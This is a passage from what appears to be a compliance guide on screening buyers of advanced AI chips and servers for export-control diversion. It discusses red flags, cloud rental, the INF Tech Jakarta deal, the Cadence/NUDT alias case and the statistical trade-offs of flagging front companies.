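The shipping papers should give the same destination as the plan. BIS's warning about consignees in unrelated trades applies to the party named as the ultimate consignee or in the "consign to" field, so it does not cover a freight company that only carries the servers from the port of Lisbon to a data centre. If the papers show the journey ending at the freight company's warehouse, the seller should ask who will collect the servers and where they are going.

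BIS suggests asking for the delivery address and the installation address separately. A real laboratory may not know the installation address yet, perhaps because it is still negotiating with two data centres. In that case the seller can accept the order and hold the shipment until the laboratory has signed a contract. The delay does little harm to a real laboratory, since the servers would otherwise sit in their boxes.

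In March 2023 the US Commerce, Treasury and Justice Departments issued a joint compliance note that lists payment from a country or business not named in the end-user statement as a warning sign. BIS's 2025 guidance on chips does not mention third-party payment. Such payments appeared in the telexes about Sharif University and in the indictment of Earthmade's owner, but they also fund a lot of honest research. A foundation may pay a supplier directly, or a leasing company may buy an expensive cluster and lease it to the institute. In those cases the payer should be able to produce a grant agreement or lease that names the institute and predates the invoice. If the payer is a trading company in a third country and has no such document, the seller should not ship until it knows whose money it is.

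BIS's older, general list of red flags includes customers who decline routine installation, training or maintenance. Service visits can reveal where equipment really is, as happened in the Sharif case when Canberra's technicians went to install the radiation counters. Experienced computing groups often install their own machines, so declining the service means little by itself. It is stranger if a buyer about to spend $10 million asks nothing about delivery dates, spare parts or the warranty, because one failed chip can stop a training run on the whole cluster.

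The data centre should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run this type of server. A general assurance that it has space is not enough. Four H200 servers in one rack draw about 41 kilowatts, while many older server rooms can cool only 5 to 10 kilowatts a rack, so a site can have enough electricity in total and still be unable to run the machines. A manager who has agreed to take the servers will know how many go in each rack. The seller should worry much more if the manager has never heard of the order than if the manager needs a week to check the cooling.

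### Small orders and hosted space

The arithmetic can reveal an order for more hardware than a laboratory could use, so it is much less useful when the order is for one or two servers. Two servers draw about 20 kilowatts, and almost any active computing group could keep their sixteen H200s busy. An order from the chemists in Kuala Lumpur would pass, and so would one from someone falsely using their name.

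The same weakness lets a diverter split a large purchase among several institutes, each with a modest and sensible plan. No single seller sees all the orders. A seller can at least add up its own orders that share a dealer, payer or delivery address, and apply the test to the total.

If the Lisbon institute rents space in a commercial data centre, confirming that the site has enough power does little to show that the order fits the institute, because such a site may have 20 megawatts, enough for almost any customer's servers. The data centre's address will have no visible connection with the institute, and its operator may refuse to discuss tenants. None of this is suspicious, because renting space is often sensible for a laboratory without a server room. The seller should ask the institute to authorise the data centre to disclose whose name is on the contract, how much power it reserves,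 and who may enter the cage or remove equipment.

The location of the data centre also affects whether the servers need a licence. If the Lisbon institute rents space in Malaysia because it is cheaper, the servers need a licence to go there, even though the buyer is Portuguese.

BIS's 10-megawatt threshold for extra scrutiny is roughly the power needed to run and cool 750 servers with eight H200s each, or 6,000 chips in total. It identifies sites that could train very large models. Every order discussed so far falls below it, so a seller who scrutinizes only orders above it will miss them all.

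### Renting out the machines

A laboratory can keep all its servers where it promised and still let someone else use them over the internet. Checking the power contract and the installation address won't detect this, so the seller, or the company that rents out the machines, has to find out who the remote users are.

As with chip sales, the location of the user's company headquarters and ultimate parent matters more than the user's own location. An engineer in Lisbon who trains a model for a Shanghai company is working for a Chinese user, but the Lisbon institute does not become Chinese because one of its doctoral students logs in from Shanghai during a family visit. Network addresses are therefore only a clue, and honest users also hide theirs behind private networks.

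A provider can trace the owners of its direct customers, just as a chip seller can, and it knows who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. It usually doesn't know what the customer is computing, because the data are confidential, and it may not notice if the customer lets a third company use its account. BIS suggests that sellers ask providers to attest that they are not giving access for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in embargoed countries or Macau. An attestation is worth more if the provider's contracts forbid customers to resell access without naming the next user.

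Usage patterns can help too. A customer who has rented 256 H200s to answer hospital patients' questions should use them mostly when patients are awake. If the chips run at full load day and night for three months, the customer is probably training something, and the formula above gives an idea of its size.

A laboratory that shares its machines with visiting researchers needs a shorter version of the same check. It should be able to list the organisations whose staff have accounts and explain how it approves new ones.

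### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained the use of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips without importing any. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of the deal. Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied Megaspeed, sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. The servers were in place in Jakarta by October 2025.

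These chips could train the Lisbon institute's 7-billion-parameter model in about five hours if they ran at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. The racks probably draw about four megawatts, so on their own they would not have reached BIS's threshold for extra scrutiny.

Aivres had found a customer, INF Tech, before Indosat bought anything. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen who also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. University representatives reportedly attended the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract. A screener would have wanted to know whether Fudan's researchers would also use the chips. INF Tech told the *Journal* that it does no research with military applications and complies with American export controls. Indosat's chief executive said that all foreign customers, American or Chinese, are subject to the same regulations.

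Lawyers considered the arrangement legal. None of Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan was on the Entity List. Chips for Indonesia did not then need a licence, and BIS still treated renting out computing power as outside its rules. A licence requirement could nevertheless have applied if the companies had known that the chips would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but nobody has shown that they knew this.

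The legal argument has one weak point. Since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence for advanced chips that are "for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. On 31 May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that this requirement still applied even though the AI Diffusion Rule was not being enforced. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered Entities Worldwide* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity. If an Indonesian company buys racks after its supplier has lined up a Chinese tenant for them, one could argue that the racks are "for" the tenant. BIS's older opinions on cloud computing support the opposite view. Under the 2026 guidance, genuine data-centre operators that otherwise follow the rules need not stop their existing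 operations.

A company that tried to repeat the deal today would need a licence for two reasons. First, Indonesia is one of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, and Indosat has no American parent. Second, the order would exceed the TPP of 12 million at which the rule on data centres begins to apply. A Blackwell chip in one of these racks has a TPP of about 40,000, so about 300 chips are enough to reach that threshold, and 2,304 chips total about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold.

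Under BIS's November rule, a data centre that was already providing this much computing to Chinese companies has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue, or it will "face future export restrictions". This deadline applies to Indosat if INF Tech still uses all its chips in Jakarta. The rule's text gives the 90 days to existing data-centre services, although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes them as applying to pending chip sales. Goods already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions, according to Morrison Foerster.

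The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, but INF Tech's declared work in finance and health does not seem to involve one. BIS will consider applications case by case, so a licence is possible.

Morrison Foerster also explains that the threshold applies to linked data centres together when they share work as a single system, so an operator with several sites has to add up what it provides to Chinese companies across the network.

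The Lisbon institute's original 256 chips would total about 4 million TPP, a third of the threshold. If it bought them honestly and later rented all of them to a Shanghai company, this rule alone would not require a licence. A seller who wants to supply a research institute rather than a small cloud business will have to limit outside use in the contract.

### The bill in the Senate

The November rule restricts rented computing indirectly, by controlling the export and transfer of the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would control remote access to them directly. Its Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, argue that it is needed because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, press release, 2025).

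The House of Representatives passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill then went to the Senate's banking committee, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) still described it in mid-November as a bill that had passed the House. It is not law, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

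Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a newer proposal, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Voluntary reporting would mostly help providers who already look closely at their customers.

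## A case in full: the Central South CAD Center

A seller's own files may hold plenty of evidence about an existing customer that it wouldn't have about a new one. Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip design tools, had enough in its files to identify one of its Chinese customers but took more than five years to act on it. The customer used the name Central South CAD Center (CSCC) but was really the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha that BIS put on the Entity List in February 2015.

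Cadence has admitted the facts, which come mainly from BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* of July 2025 and the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025). Both quote the company's internal e-mails at length, so readers can follow what different employees saw and what they did about it.

### Tools for designing chips

Cadence sold CSCC tools for designing chips, not AI chips themselves. The tools included electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to lay out a chip and simulate its behavior, and hardware for the same purpose, such as emulators, which imitate an unfinished chip so that engineers can test it before it is made. Cadence also supplied ready-made circuit designs, known as IP, that customers can build into their own chips. BIS counted 56 transactions between 2015 and 2020, worth $45.3 million: 10 sales of hardware ($22.0 million), 17 of software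 ($2.6 million) and 7 of designs ($10.8 million), plus 22 loans of equipment ($9.9 million).

These tools mattered because NUDT builds supercomputers. According to BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the university had used American processors and circuit boards to produce TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which the US government believed were used in work on nuclear explosions. The listing restricted NUDT's supply of finished American parts, but a supercomputer maker with EDA tools can design its own processors.

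The tools were only lightly controlled, and for most of the period an ordinary Chinese chip company could buy them without a licence. The exports were unlawful because of who the customer was, so checking the product would not have revealed a problem. Checking whether the order suited the customer would not have helped either, since a chip-design centre needs chip-design tools.

### An old account

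CSCC had been a Cadence customer since 2002, thirteen years before BIS listed NUDT, so it is unlikely that anyone invented the name to get round the listing. The name sounded harmless to an outsider, and someone who knew Changsha might even have taken CSCC for part of Central South University, a separate institution in the same city.

Cadence's customer database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha. That address does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on NUDT's campus. BIS does not explain how the wrong street name got into the database, and it may have started as a typing error.

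The CSCC name became useful once NUDT was on the list. On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer e-mailed colleagues that any sales to NUDT would now need a licence. Three months later, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to write NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016, the Cadence salesperson responsible for CSCC wrote to an NUDT professor that future projects could use the name of CSCC or any other entity. The professor replied that they could carry on as CSCC.

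Cadence kept doing business with CSCC for another four and a half years. It held back new hardware for a time in 2016, but only because CSCC was late in paying. In January 2019, after export compliance questions came up, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter of assurance that no prohibited user or use was involved. BIS does not record what CSCC answered, but Cadence did not stop the sales until September 2020.

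### Who saw what

The sales team had the most evidence, some of it from before the listing. In June 2014 a salesperson asked for invitation letters so that seven people from CSCC could attend training in France. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary addressed all seven letters to the School of Computer at NUDT and wrote in each that NUDT would pay the expenses. It issued similar letters in 2016 and 2017, after NUDT was listed. After a trip to Changsha in September 2017, a salesperson filed an expense report that named the customer as Central South CAD Center in one place and as NUDT in two others.

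The sales records also showed NUDT's involvement. According to the Department of Justice, employees e-mailed software licence keys for CSCC's contract to people at NUDT addresses, and an August 2018 agreement for a hardware accelerator listed NUDT's procurement centre as a party. Sales staff also asked for hardware to be delivered to NUDT addresses that differed from those on CSCC's purchase orders.

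Technicians then went to those addresses. In May 2020 engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate. One technician described the site as a "military based campus", and another said the facility had no e-mail or internet access because it was military and had very strict rules. They could see where the machines had gone, as could the technicians who installed radiation counters for Sharif University in a garage near Karaj.

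Cadence's finance department had reviewed CSCC's credit since 2011 without ever obtaining any financial information about it. In April 2020 a vice president in finance asked whether any existed. A credit manager answered that "there is literally nothing about them in English", that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either, and that two of the main credit databases did not list the company. The vice president suggested relying on CSCC's payment history instead. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of goods to CSCC, about a third of the five-year total, in roughly five months.

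Senior managers knew that CSCC was linked to the TianHe supercomputer. In August 2016 the vice president for the Asia Pacific region complained to a more senior colleague that Cadence was losing business by withholding hardware, and described CSCC as the "fabless maker for the China TianHe supercomputer" (a fabless company designs chips but has no factory). In June 2017 he called it the "design arm" of TianHe's maker. The recipient replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs." The vice president did not mention NUDT in either e-mail. But BIS had publicly given the TianHe machines as its reason for listing the university, so anyone who had read the notice had good reason to ask how CSCC and the university were related.

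### Why nobody stopped the sales

Some employees, though not all, knew only part of the story. The credit manager knew that CSCC did not appear in public records but had no reason to read the technicians' work orders. The technicians knew where the equipment was but may never have seen the Entity List. Each department also had its own question to answer, and the answer was usually good enough for the sale to proceed. Finance staff needed to know whether CSCC would pay, and a long record of payments is decent evidence of that, whoever the customer really is.

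The account executive and some of the managers above, however, knew nearly all the relevant facts. In March 2016 a regional sales director said in a presentation that the United States had "embargoed" NUDT. The account executive and a vice president of sales for Asia Pacific, apparently the same man who wrote the e-mails about TianHe, both attended. These people had also had training. Cadence's export control officer had taught staff in China to report warning signs, and at least one course gave as examples a customer directly involved with the Chinese military and an address at a known prohibited destination.

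Some employees kept what they knew from the people who could have acted on it. In October 2019 a sales group director had a colleague recall a weekly e-mail about Chinese customers and resend it without the reference to the People's Liberation Army in connection with CSCC. The rule about English and Chinese names probably had a similar effect, since a compliance officer in California searching the company's English correspondence would have been less likely to find the university's name.

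The account executive had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, because commissions that may have come from CSCC sales made up almost half of their total pay in 2020. For the two sales directors and the vice president, the share was between 0.47 and 1.44 per cent, so these commissions explain little of their behaviour. They may have cared more about meeting their overall sales targets or not losing what the sales team called a "key account" to a competitor. The vice president was also on friendly terms with the head of CSCC, though in September 2018, when a loan of equipment was held up, he wrote that he was "sick and tired" of the man's complaints.

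Until 2019 Cadence had one export control officer for the whole company. That officer's e-mail on the day of the listing was correct, but it relied on the recipients to disclose any dealings with NUDT, and several of them had reasons not to.

### The review of 2020

In 2020, Cadence's compliance staff, rather than its sales team, reviewed the company's Chinese customers one by one because BIS had announced tighter rules on sales to military users in China. They found no public record that CSCC existed. They also found in Cadence's own files that CSCC's contacts had NUDT e-mail addresses and that Cadence hardware was on NUDT's campus. Cadence ended the relationship on about 10 September.

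The review needed only a public search and the company's own records, both of which had been available for years.

After making the discovery, Cadence agreed to let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a chip-design company that supplied processors for the TianHe computers. Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a legal entity separate from NUDT, checked that its corporate addresses had no connection with the university, and obtained a signed certificate about how Phytium would use the tools. Phytium was not on the Entity List at the time.

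But among themselves, Cadence employees described CSCC and Phytium as the same customer. The two shared staff, and the head of CSCC wrote to a Cadence executive in October 2020 that CSCC was "effectively" Phytium. An August 2019 testing agreement, which Cadence already had, placed Phytium's Changsha branch on NUDT's campus. When staff discussed how to recover the equipment on loan, a vice president advised, "Our first priority is to keep them happy."

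Even if Phytium had been completely independent, Cadence could not lawfully have transferred these goods to it or anyone else, because Cadence knew they had already gone to NUDT illegally. Cadence transferred the software and designs between November 2020 and February 2021. It was still planning to move the hardware to a new laboratory in Changsha, at a site not yet chosen, when a further internal review led it to stop dealing with Phytium on 31 March 2021. BIS put Phytium on the Entity List eight days later.

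BIS listed CSCC by name only later. In November 2021 it warned Cadence by letter that it saw too great a risk of CSCC being NUDT's "agent, front, or shell company", according to the Department of Justice's *Information*, the document that formally charged Cadence. In June 2022 BIS added CSCC to NUDT's entry as an alias, along with one other alias and three addresses (BIS, *Addition of Entities, Revision and Correction of Entries, and Removal of Entities*, 2022). This was more than seven years after NUDT was first listed and 21 months after Cadence had stopped selling to CSCC.

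### Knowing, and having reason to know

The civil and criminal cases rest on different claims about what people at Cadence knew. BIS charged that the company had "reason to know" that CSCC was NUDT. In export law, that includes being aware of a high probability that it was, so BIS did not need to show that any particular employee was certain. Its claim about the finance staff is only that they had information that should have made them look further.

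The criminal charge was conspiracy to break the export rules, which requires knowing and wilful conduct. The plea agreement therefore states that certain employees of the Chinese subsidiary knew that CSCC was an alias and that NUDT was on the list, and concealed the connection from colleagues, including compliance staff. It doesn't claim that everyone who handled the account knew. For the transfers to Phytium, it states more broadly that both Cadence and its subsidiary knew, because by then they had the compliance review's findings.

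A parent company cannot defend itself by saying that its subsidiary hid the facts from it. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that Cadence itself pleaded guilty, although most of the detailed allegations concern its employees in China.

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy, pay a criminal fine of $72.5 million, forfeit the goods' value of $45.3 million, and pay BIS a civil penalty of $95.3 million. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the total was about $140.6 million, roughly three times the value of the goods. The plea needed a judge's approval, and the department's case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), listed no sentence when it was last updated that September. Cadence must also audit its export controls twice for BIS, and the first report is due by March 2027.

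The fine was 20 per cent below the maximum because Cadence had cooperated and improved its compliance programme. Cadence got no credit for voluntary disclosure because, although it found the problem in September 2020 and closed the account, it did not report itself to the Justice Department. BIS sent a subpoena the following February. According to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence also lost some credit for cooperation because it had not done enough on its own initiative to obtain employees' messages and arrange interviews with staff in China.

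BIS's penalty also covered three violations unrelated to NUDT. Cadence had closed the accounts of three other customers, including the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, when they were added to the Entity List, but gaps in its systems let them keep downloading software. Most of the software was locked, and Cadence did not send them the keys. Sellers that stop taking a customer's orders also need to block its downloads.

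### Which checks would have worked in 2015

Suppose that a compliance officer at Cadence had reviewed the CSCC account in the year of the listing, using only what was available then.

| Check | What it would have found in 2015 | Would it have exposed the alias? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the Entity List for "Central South CAD Center" | NUDT's entry had no aliases | No |
| Compare CSCC's address with the list | NUDT's entry gave only an address on Garden Road | No |
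| Look up CSCC's address on a map | No 54 Beiya Road; a 54 Deya Road on NUDT's campus | Yes |
| Ask for CSCC's Chinese legal name and registration | Probably no registration, since the 2020 review found no public record | Probably |
| Search Cadence's own files for NUDT | Seven invitations from June 2014 | Yes |
| Look at the contacts' e-mail addresses | A professor at an NUDT address, by July at the latest | Yes |
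| Ask CSCC for a signed assurance | A statement from the people using the alias | No |

Matching names against the list failed because BIS did not yet have this name, which no software could have fixed. In the 2015 notice, BIS said it gave no advance warning of listings partly because the organisations concerned might "set up additional aliases" or change their addresses. In June 2019 it added two addresses on Deya Road to NUDT's entry. After that, a search that tolerated spelling mistakes might have flagged Beiya Road, though the street numbers still didn't match.

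In a search of Cadence's own files, the officer takes each newly listed name and checks whether it appears anywhere in the company's dealings, rather than checking whether each customer is on the list. For NUDT, that would have turned up letters less than eight months old. The search would need to cover the Chinese name as well as the English one, and it would produce false alarms, because staff of a large university appear at conferences and on mailing lists for innocent reasons. It would also depend on access, since many of the relevant records were with the Chinese subsidiary, where some of the people who could have helped were hiding the dealings with NUDT.

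Looking up the address on a map may therefore have been the best check. It would have taken a few minutes, and an officer in California could have done it without the sales team's help. A nonexistent address would not have proved that the customer was NUDT, since addresses are often garbled in translation. But someone would have had to ask where CSCC was, which the technicians could have answered.

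A signed assurance was the weakest of these checks because it relied on the honesty of the customer being checked. Cadence asked for one twice. Sales continued after it asked CSCC in 2019. In October 2020 Phytium signed a certificate promising that nobody connected with an organisation on the Entity List would use Cadence's products. Two months later Cadence needed a contact at each of the two customers for its annual inventory audit, and the account executive named the same NUDT professor for both.

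## Weighing the signs without condemning small laboratories

Cadence's files held direct evidence about CSCC, including e-mails from a professor at the listed university. A seller rarely has anything so clear about a new research customer. The only signs may be a bare website, a vague answer about electricity, or an address in a shared building. Fronts probably show each of these more often than real laboratories do, but no single one is strong evidence of a front. When fronts are rare, most buyers who show any one of these signs will be real laboratories.

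### Twenty fronts among ten thousand customers

Suppose, using invented figures, that sellers of AI servers take on 10,000 new research customers, 20 of which are fronts. Eighty per cent of the fronts have a thin web presence, and so do 15 per cent of the real laboratories. A screener who flags every customer that has a thin web presence will flag 16 fronts and 1,497 laboratories. Only about 1 per cent of the flagged customers are fronts, even though a front is about five times as likely as a laboratory to show this sign.

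The screener next asks the marked customers whether the site has enough power for the servers. Seventy per cent of fronts and 3 per cent of laboratories cannot confirm that it does, which leaves 11 fronts and 45 laboratories marked. Finally, the screener looks for customers who share an address with a listed party, as 30 per cent of fronts and 0.1 per cent of laboratories do.

| Signs the customer must show | Fronts marked | Laboratories marked | Fronts as a share of those marked | Fronts missed |
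|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Thin web presence | 16 | 1,497 | 1.1% | 4 |
| The same, and unconfirmed power | 11.2 | 44.9 | 20% | 8.8 |
| The same, and a shared address | 3.4 | 0.04 | 98.7% | 16.6 |

Bayes' rule gives the same results more quickly. The odds that a customer is a front start at 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. Each sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of fronts that show it divided by the share of laboratories that do. The ratios here are about 5 for the website, 23 for the power supply and 300 for the address. Together they raise the odds to about 75 to 1. The address alone would raise them to 300 to 499, so a customer with only that sign, the strongest of the three, would still more likely be a laboratory.

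A seller who refuses only customers with all three signs will almost never refuse a real laboratory, but will catch only three or four of the 20 fronts. Refusing anyone with at least one sign would stop 19 fronts, but would also turn away about 1,760 laboratories. Refusing customers with both a thin web presence and unconfirmed power would stop 11 fronts and turn away 45 laboratories. No cut-off does well on both counts, so the seller needs better evidence to catch more fronts without refusing more laboratories.

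Measurements of real detection systems show the same trade-off. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) compared ways of finding business accounts that criminals had hijacked. The method with the fewest false alarms raised 20 and missed 31 of the 50 hijacked accounts. A more elaborate method missed 17 but raised 41 false alarms, 32 of them from legitimate businesses that had changed their content, language or target market. A chemistry group that starts training AI models makes the same kind of innocent change.

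### When one cause produces several signs

Multiplying the ratios is only valid if the signs are independent, meaning that a laboratory with a thin website is no more likely than any other to have trouble confirming its power supply. Among real laboratories, the signs aren't independent. Suppose four researchers who left a university three months ago have a one-page website, rent desks in a science park and are still comparing data centres. They could show all three signs only because their laboratory is new.

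Suppose the overall rates stay the same, but 15 per cent of the genuine laboratories with thin websites cannot confirm their power, instead of 3 per cent. The first two signs together now mark 225 genuine laboratories along with the 11 fronts, and the share of fronts drops from 20 per cent to under 5. If 1 per cent of those 225 also share a building with a listed party, about 60 per cent of the institutions with all three signs are fronts, whereas a screener who had multiplied the ratios would be 99 per cent sure that any one of them was a front.

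Warning signs can also be correlated among fronts. A careless front may neglect its website, power supply and address, while a careful one attends to all three. Combining signs then catches more careless fronts but no careful ones.

Before adding up signs, a screener should therefore ask whether one ordinary fact about the buyer would explain them all. If the laboratory's age explains three signs, they count as little more than one. But age does not explain why a trading company in another country is paying, or why the named chief scientist has never heard of the order.

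### The October 2022 flags

One of BIS's red flags covers customers who had no advanced AI chips before October 2022, and another covers those who did but have bought them at a much higher rate since. Almost any growing laboratory matches one of these. Any AI laboratory that opened in the last four years will also fail BIS's check on the date of incorporation.

A company's registration date was a more useful sign at first. A diverter who lost a supplier in October 2022 might well register a new company, and ALX Solutions, the company in one of the California prosecutions, was founded shortly after the licence requirement began. In early 2023, a three-month-old firm ordering hundreds of servers stood out. By December 2026, the companies registered since October 2022 include four years' worth of honest start-ups, in a field that grew enormously over that time. If 95 per cent of fronts and 80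 per cent of real new customers were registered after that date (again, invented figures), a match would raise the probability of a front from 0.20 to 0.24 per cent.

A seller still can't ignore a flag that BIS has published, because BIS could cite it later. A short note in the file can resolve the flag by recording when the laboratory opened, who founded it and who is paying for the servers. The opening date is more informative about a trading company or cloud provider whose founders have no research history and that had no other reason to appear when it did.

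### Fronts can read the list too

BIS published its flags for sellers to use, but diverters can read them too. The website is the easiest sign to fix. If fronts improved their sites until only 15 per cent looked thin, the same as for real laboratories, a thin website would no longer help a screener distinguish between them. If the share of fronts with thin sites fell below that, a thin website would become slight evidence that a laboratory was real.

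Tax evaders in Ecuador appear to have adapted to a published rule in this way. *Ghosting the tax authority* studied firms that claimed false costs by recording purchases from "ghost" suppliers, and compared these with the same firms' purchases from regular suppliers. The ghost purchases bunched more heavily just below $5,000, the amount at which firms had to pay through the formal financial system. They also came late in the tax year, when a firm could better judge how much it needed in false costs.

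A chip seller that examines every order above four servers should expect some orders for exactly four. It can keep its threshold private and check a few smaller orders at random. Warning signs that are hard to remove will stay useful longer than those that are easy to remove, for the same reason that hard-to-fake evidence is worth more.

### How many fronts are there?

The figure of 20 in 10,000 has no basis in data, and the answer depends heavily on it. A customer with a thin website and unconfirmed power would have about a 2 per cent chance of being a front if there were 2 fronts among the 10,000, and a 72 per cent chance if there were 200. Two screeners could agree on every fact in a file and still reach opposite conclusions because they started with different beliefs about how common fronts are.

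Official checks don't settle whether a laboratory is genuine. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found that the bureau's officers carry out post-shipment checks on less than 1 per cent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. They don't choose those items at random. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, according to the audit, they carried out 676 checks that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. Officials rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. An unverified rating means that an officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or nobody could find it.

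The failure rate was between 6 and 20 per cent, depending on how many of the unverified cases were really violations. That is far above 20 in 10,000, but officials were looking for suspicious shipments, and they did so inconsistently. One specialist searched transactions up to 12 months old, another went back five years, and none carried out a risk assessment. The result is neither a random sample of buyers nor a reliable sample of the riskiest ones.

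The State Department runs a similar programme for military goods, called Blue Lantern. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, officials reviewed 173,514 watch-list matches in fiscal year 2025 and began checks on just over 390 authorisations or applications. They closed more than 350 cases, 27 per cent of them unfavourably. They were unable to confirm that the foreign party existed in only nine cases, under 3 per cent of a group that officials had already picked out for checking. Refusal to cooperate was much more common, with 55 cases. Regional rates changed sharply from one year to the next. The unfavourable share rose from 17 to 50 per cent in South and Central Asia and fell from 40 to 10 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, so a seller who used these rates to decide which regions to distrust would have had to reverse the ranking within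 a year.

Researchers who look for shell companies in tax data face the same gap. *Who's bogus?* (2018), which trained a model on value added tax returns from Delhi, explains that the firms inspectors had not caught could not be classified, since some were legitimate and others were bogus but undetected. A chip seller's old orders present the same problem, because an order without a complaint may have been honest or a successful diversion.

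### How well screening works when someone measures it

No public study measures how accurately chip sellers identify false research institutions. The closest evidence, from banks, tax offices and company registers, is not encouraging.

For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up a dozen real shell companies and sent over 15,000 e-mails from them to 5,000 banks, asking for corporate accounts. They varied at random how risky the customer looked and how much revenue it promised. The risk came from the companies' countries, some of which people associate with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion. Banks are supposed to look harder at riskier customers, but risk made little difference to how often they offered accounts or properly identified the owners. The promised revenue made no difference, which suggests that greed was not the explanation. The researchers think that banks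 may simply follow routines. If so, a longer list of red flags won't much help a seller whose staff send every customer the same form and file whatever comes back.

In an earlier experiment, researchers posed as customers of firms that set up companies for clients. According to EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, the firms failed to demand proper identification in 48 per cent of their replies, and in 22 per cent they asked for no documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules much better than those in rich countries, so a screener who relied on a country's reputation would have suspected the wrong firms.

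In 2009 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also tested American sellers by posing as a buyer of sensitive equipment, using fictitious people, a front company and ordinary mailboxes. Ensign's *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls* reports that the agency obtained accelerometers used in "smart" bombs and gyro chips used to guide missiles, and then exported goods without detection. Sales inside the United States did not require a licence, so the sellers had less reason to ask questions than a chip seller has today. The test shows that a front company could succeed, but it does not measure how often fronts do.

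There are more precise figures for software that compares names. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) tested whether programs could tell which company names belonged to the same corporate family. A program that compares short runs of letters falsely matched none of the pairs chosen at random, but 4.6 per cent of the pairs of unrelated names that shared a distinctive word. A screener mostly sees the second kind of pair, because a search of the government's lists returns entries with similar names. If a search returns ten entries, and each has an independent 4.6 per cent chance of being falsely matched, a real laboratory has a 38 per cent chance of at least one false match.

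Matching by name also misses a lot. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) checked a cautious name-matching method against official company numbers for about a million Swiss records. The method missed 58 per cent of the pairs that shared an official number but had different names, an error that lets aliases through. About 27 per cent of the pairs it did match were different companies.

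Even a good model may not improve enforcement. Reich (2019) describes how the Delhi model was trained on bogus firms that inspectors had already caught, then used to find current firms that behaved similarly. Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, tried such a model in an Indian state and kept a random group of firms out of the inspections for comparison. The model accurately identified non-existent firms, both in simulation and when inspectors visited, but the inspections did not significantly increase the number of fraudulent registrations the tax department cancelled or the amount of tax it recovered. The researchers attribute this to selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing procedures.

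Senegal's tax administration compared a risk score with its inspectors' choice of firms to audit. The score followed international practice but used no machine learning. According to *How To Target Enforcement* (2021), audits of the firms that inspectors chose recovered more money, because inspectors picked larger firms. Giving inspectors extra information did not significantly raise the amount recovered, though it made the audits more likely to be completed. These results don't show that scores are useless, but a seller who buys a product with "98 per cent accuracy" should ask what it was tested on and whether anyone acted on the results. In the invented example, a program that called every customer a real laboratory would be 99.8 per cent accurate.

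### What false suspicion costs

The most obvious harm to a real laboratory is a refused order. The laboratory may find another supplier, or it may lose a grant that it had to spend by the end of the year. Delay costs money too. The Bureau of Industry and Security took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. If a seller applies for a licence only to settle its own doubts, and the laboratory rents sixteen H200s in the meantime at $3 per chip per hour, the laboratory will spend about $71,000 on rent. A large company can absorb that, but it may equal a researcher's salary in a group of six.

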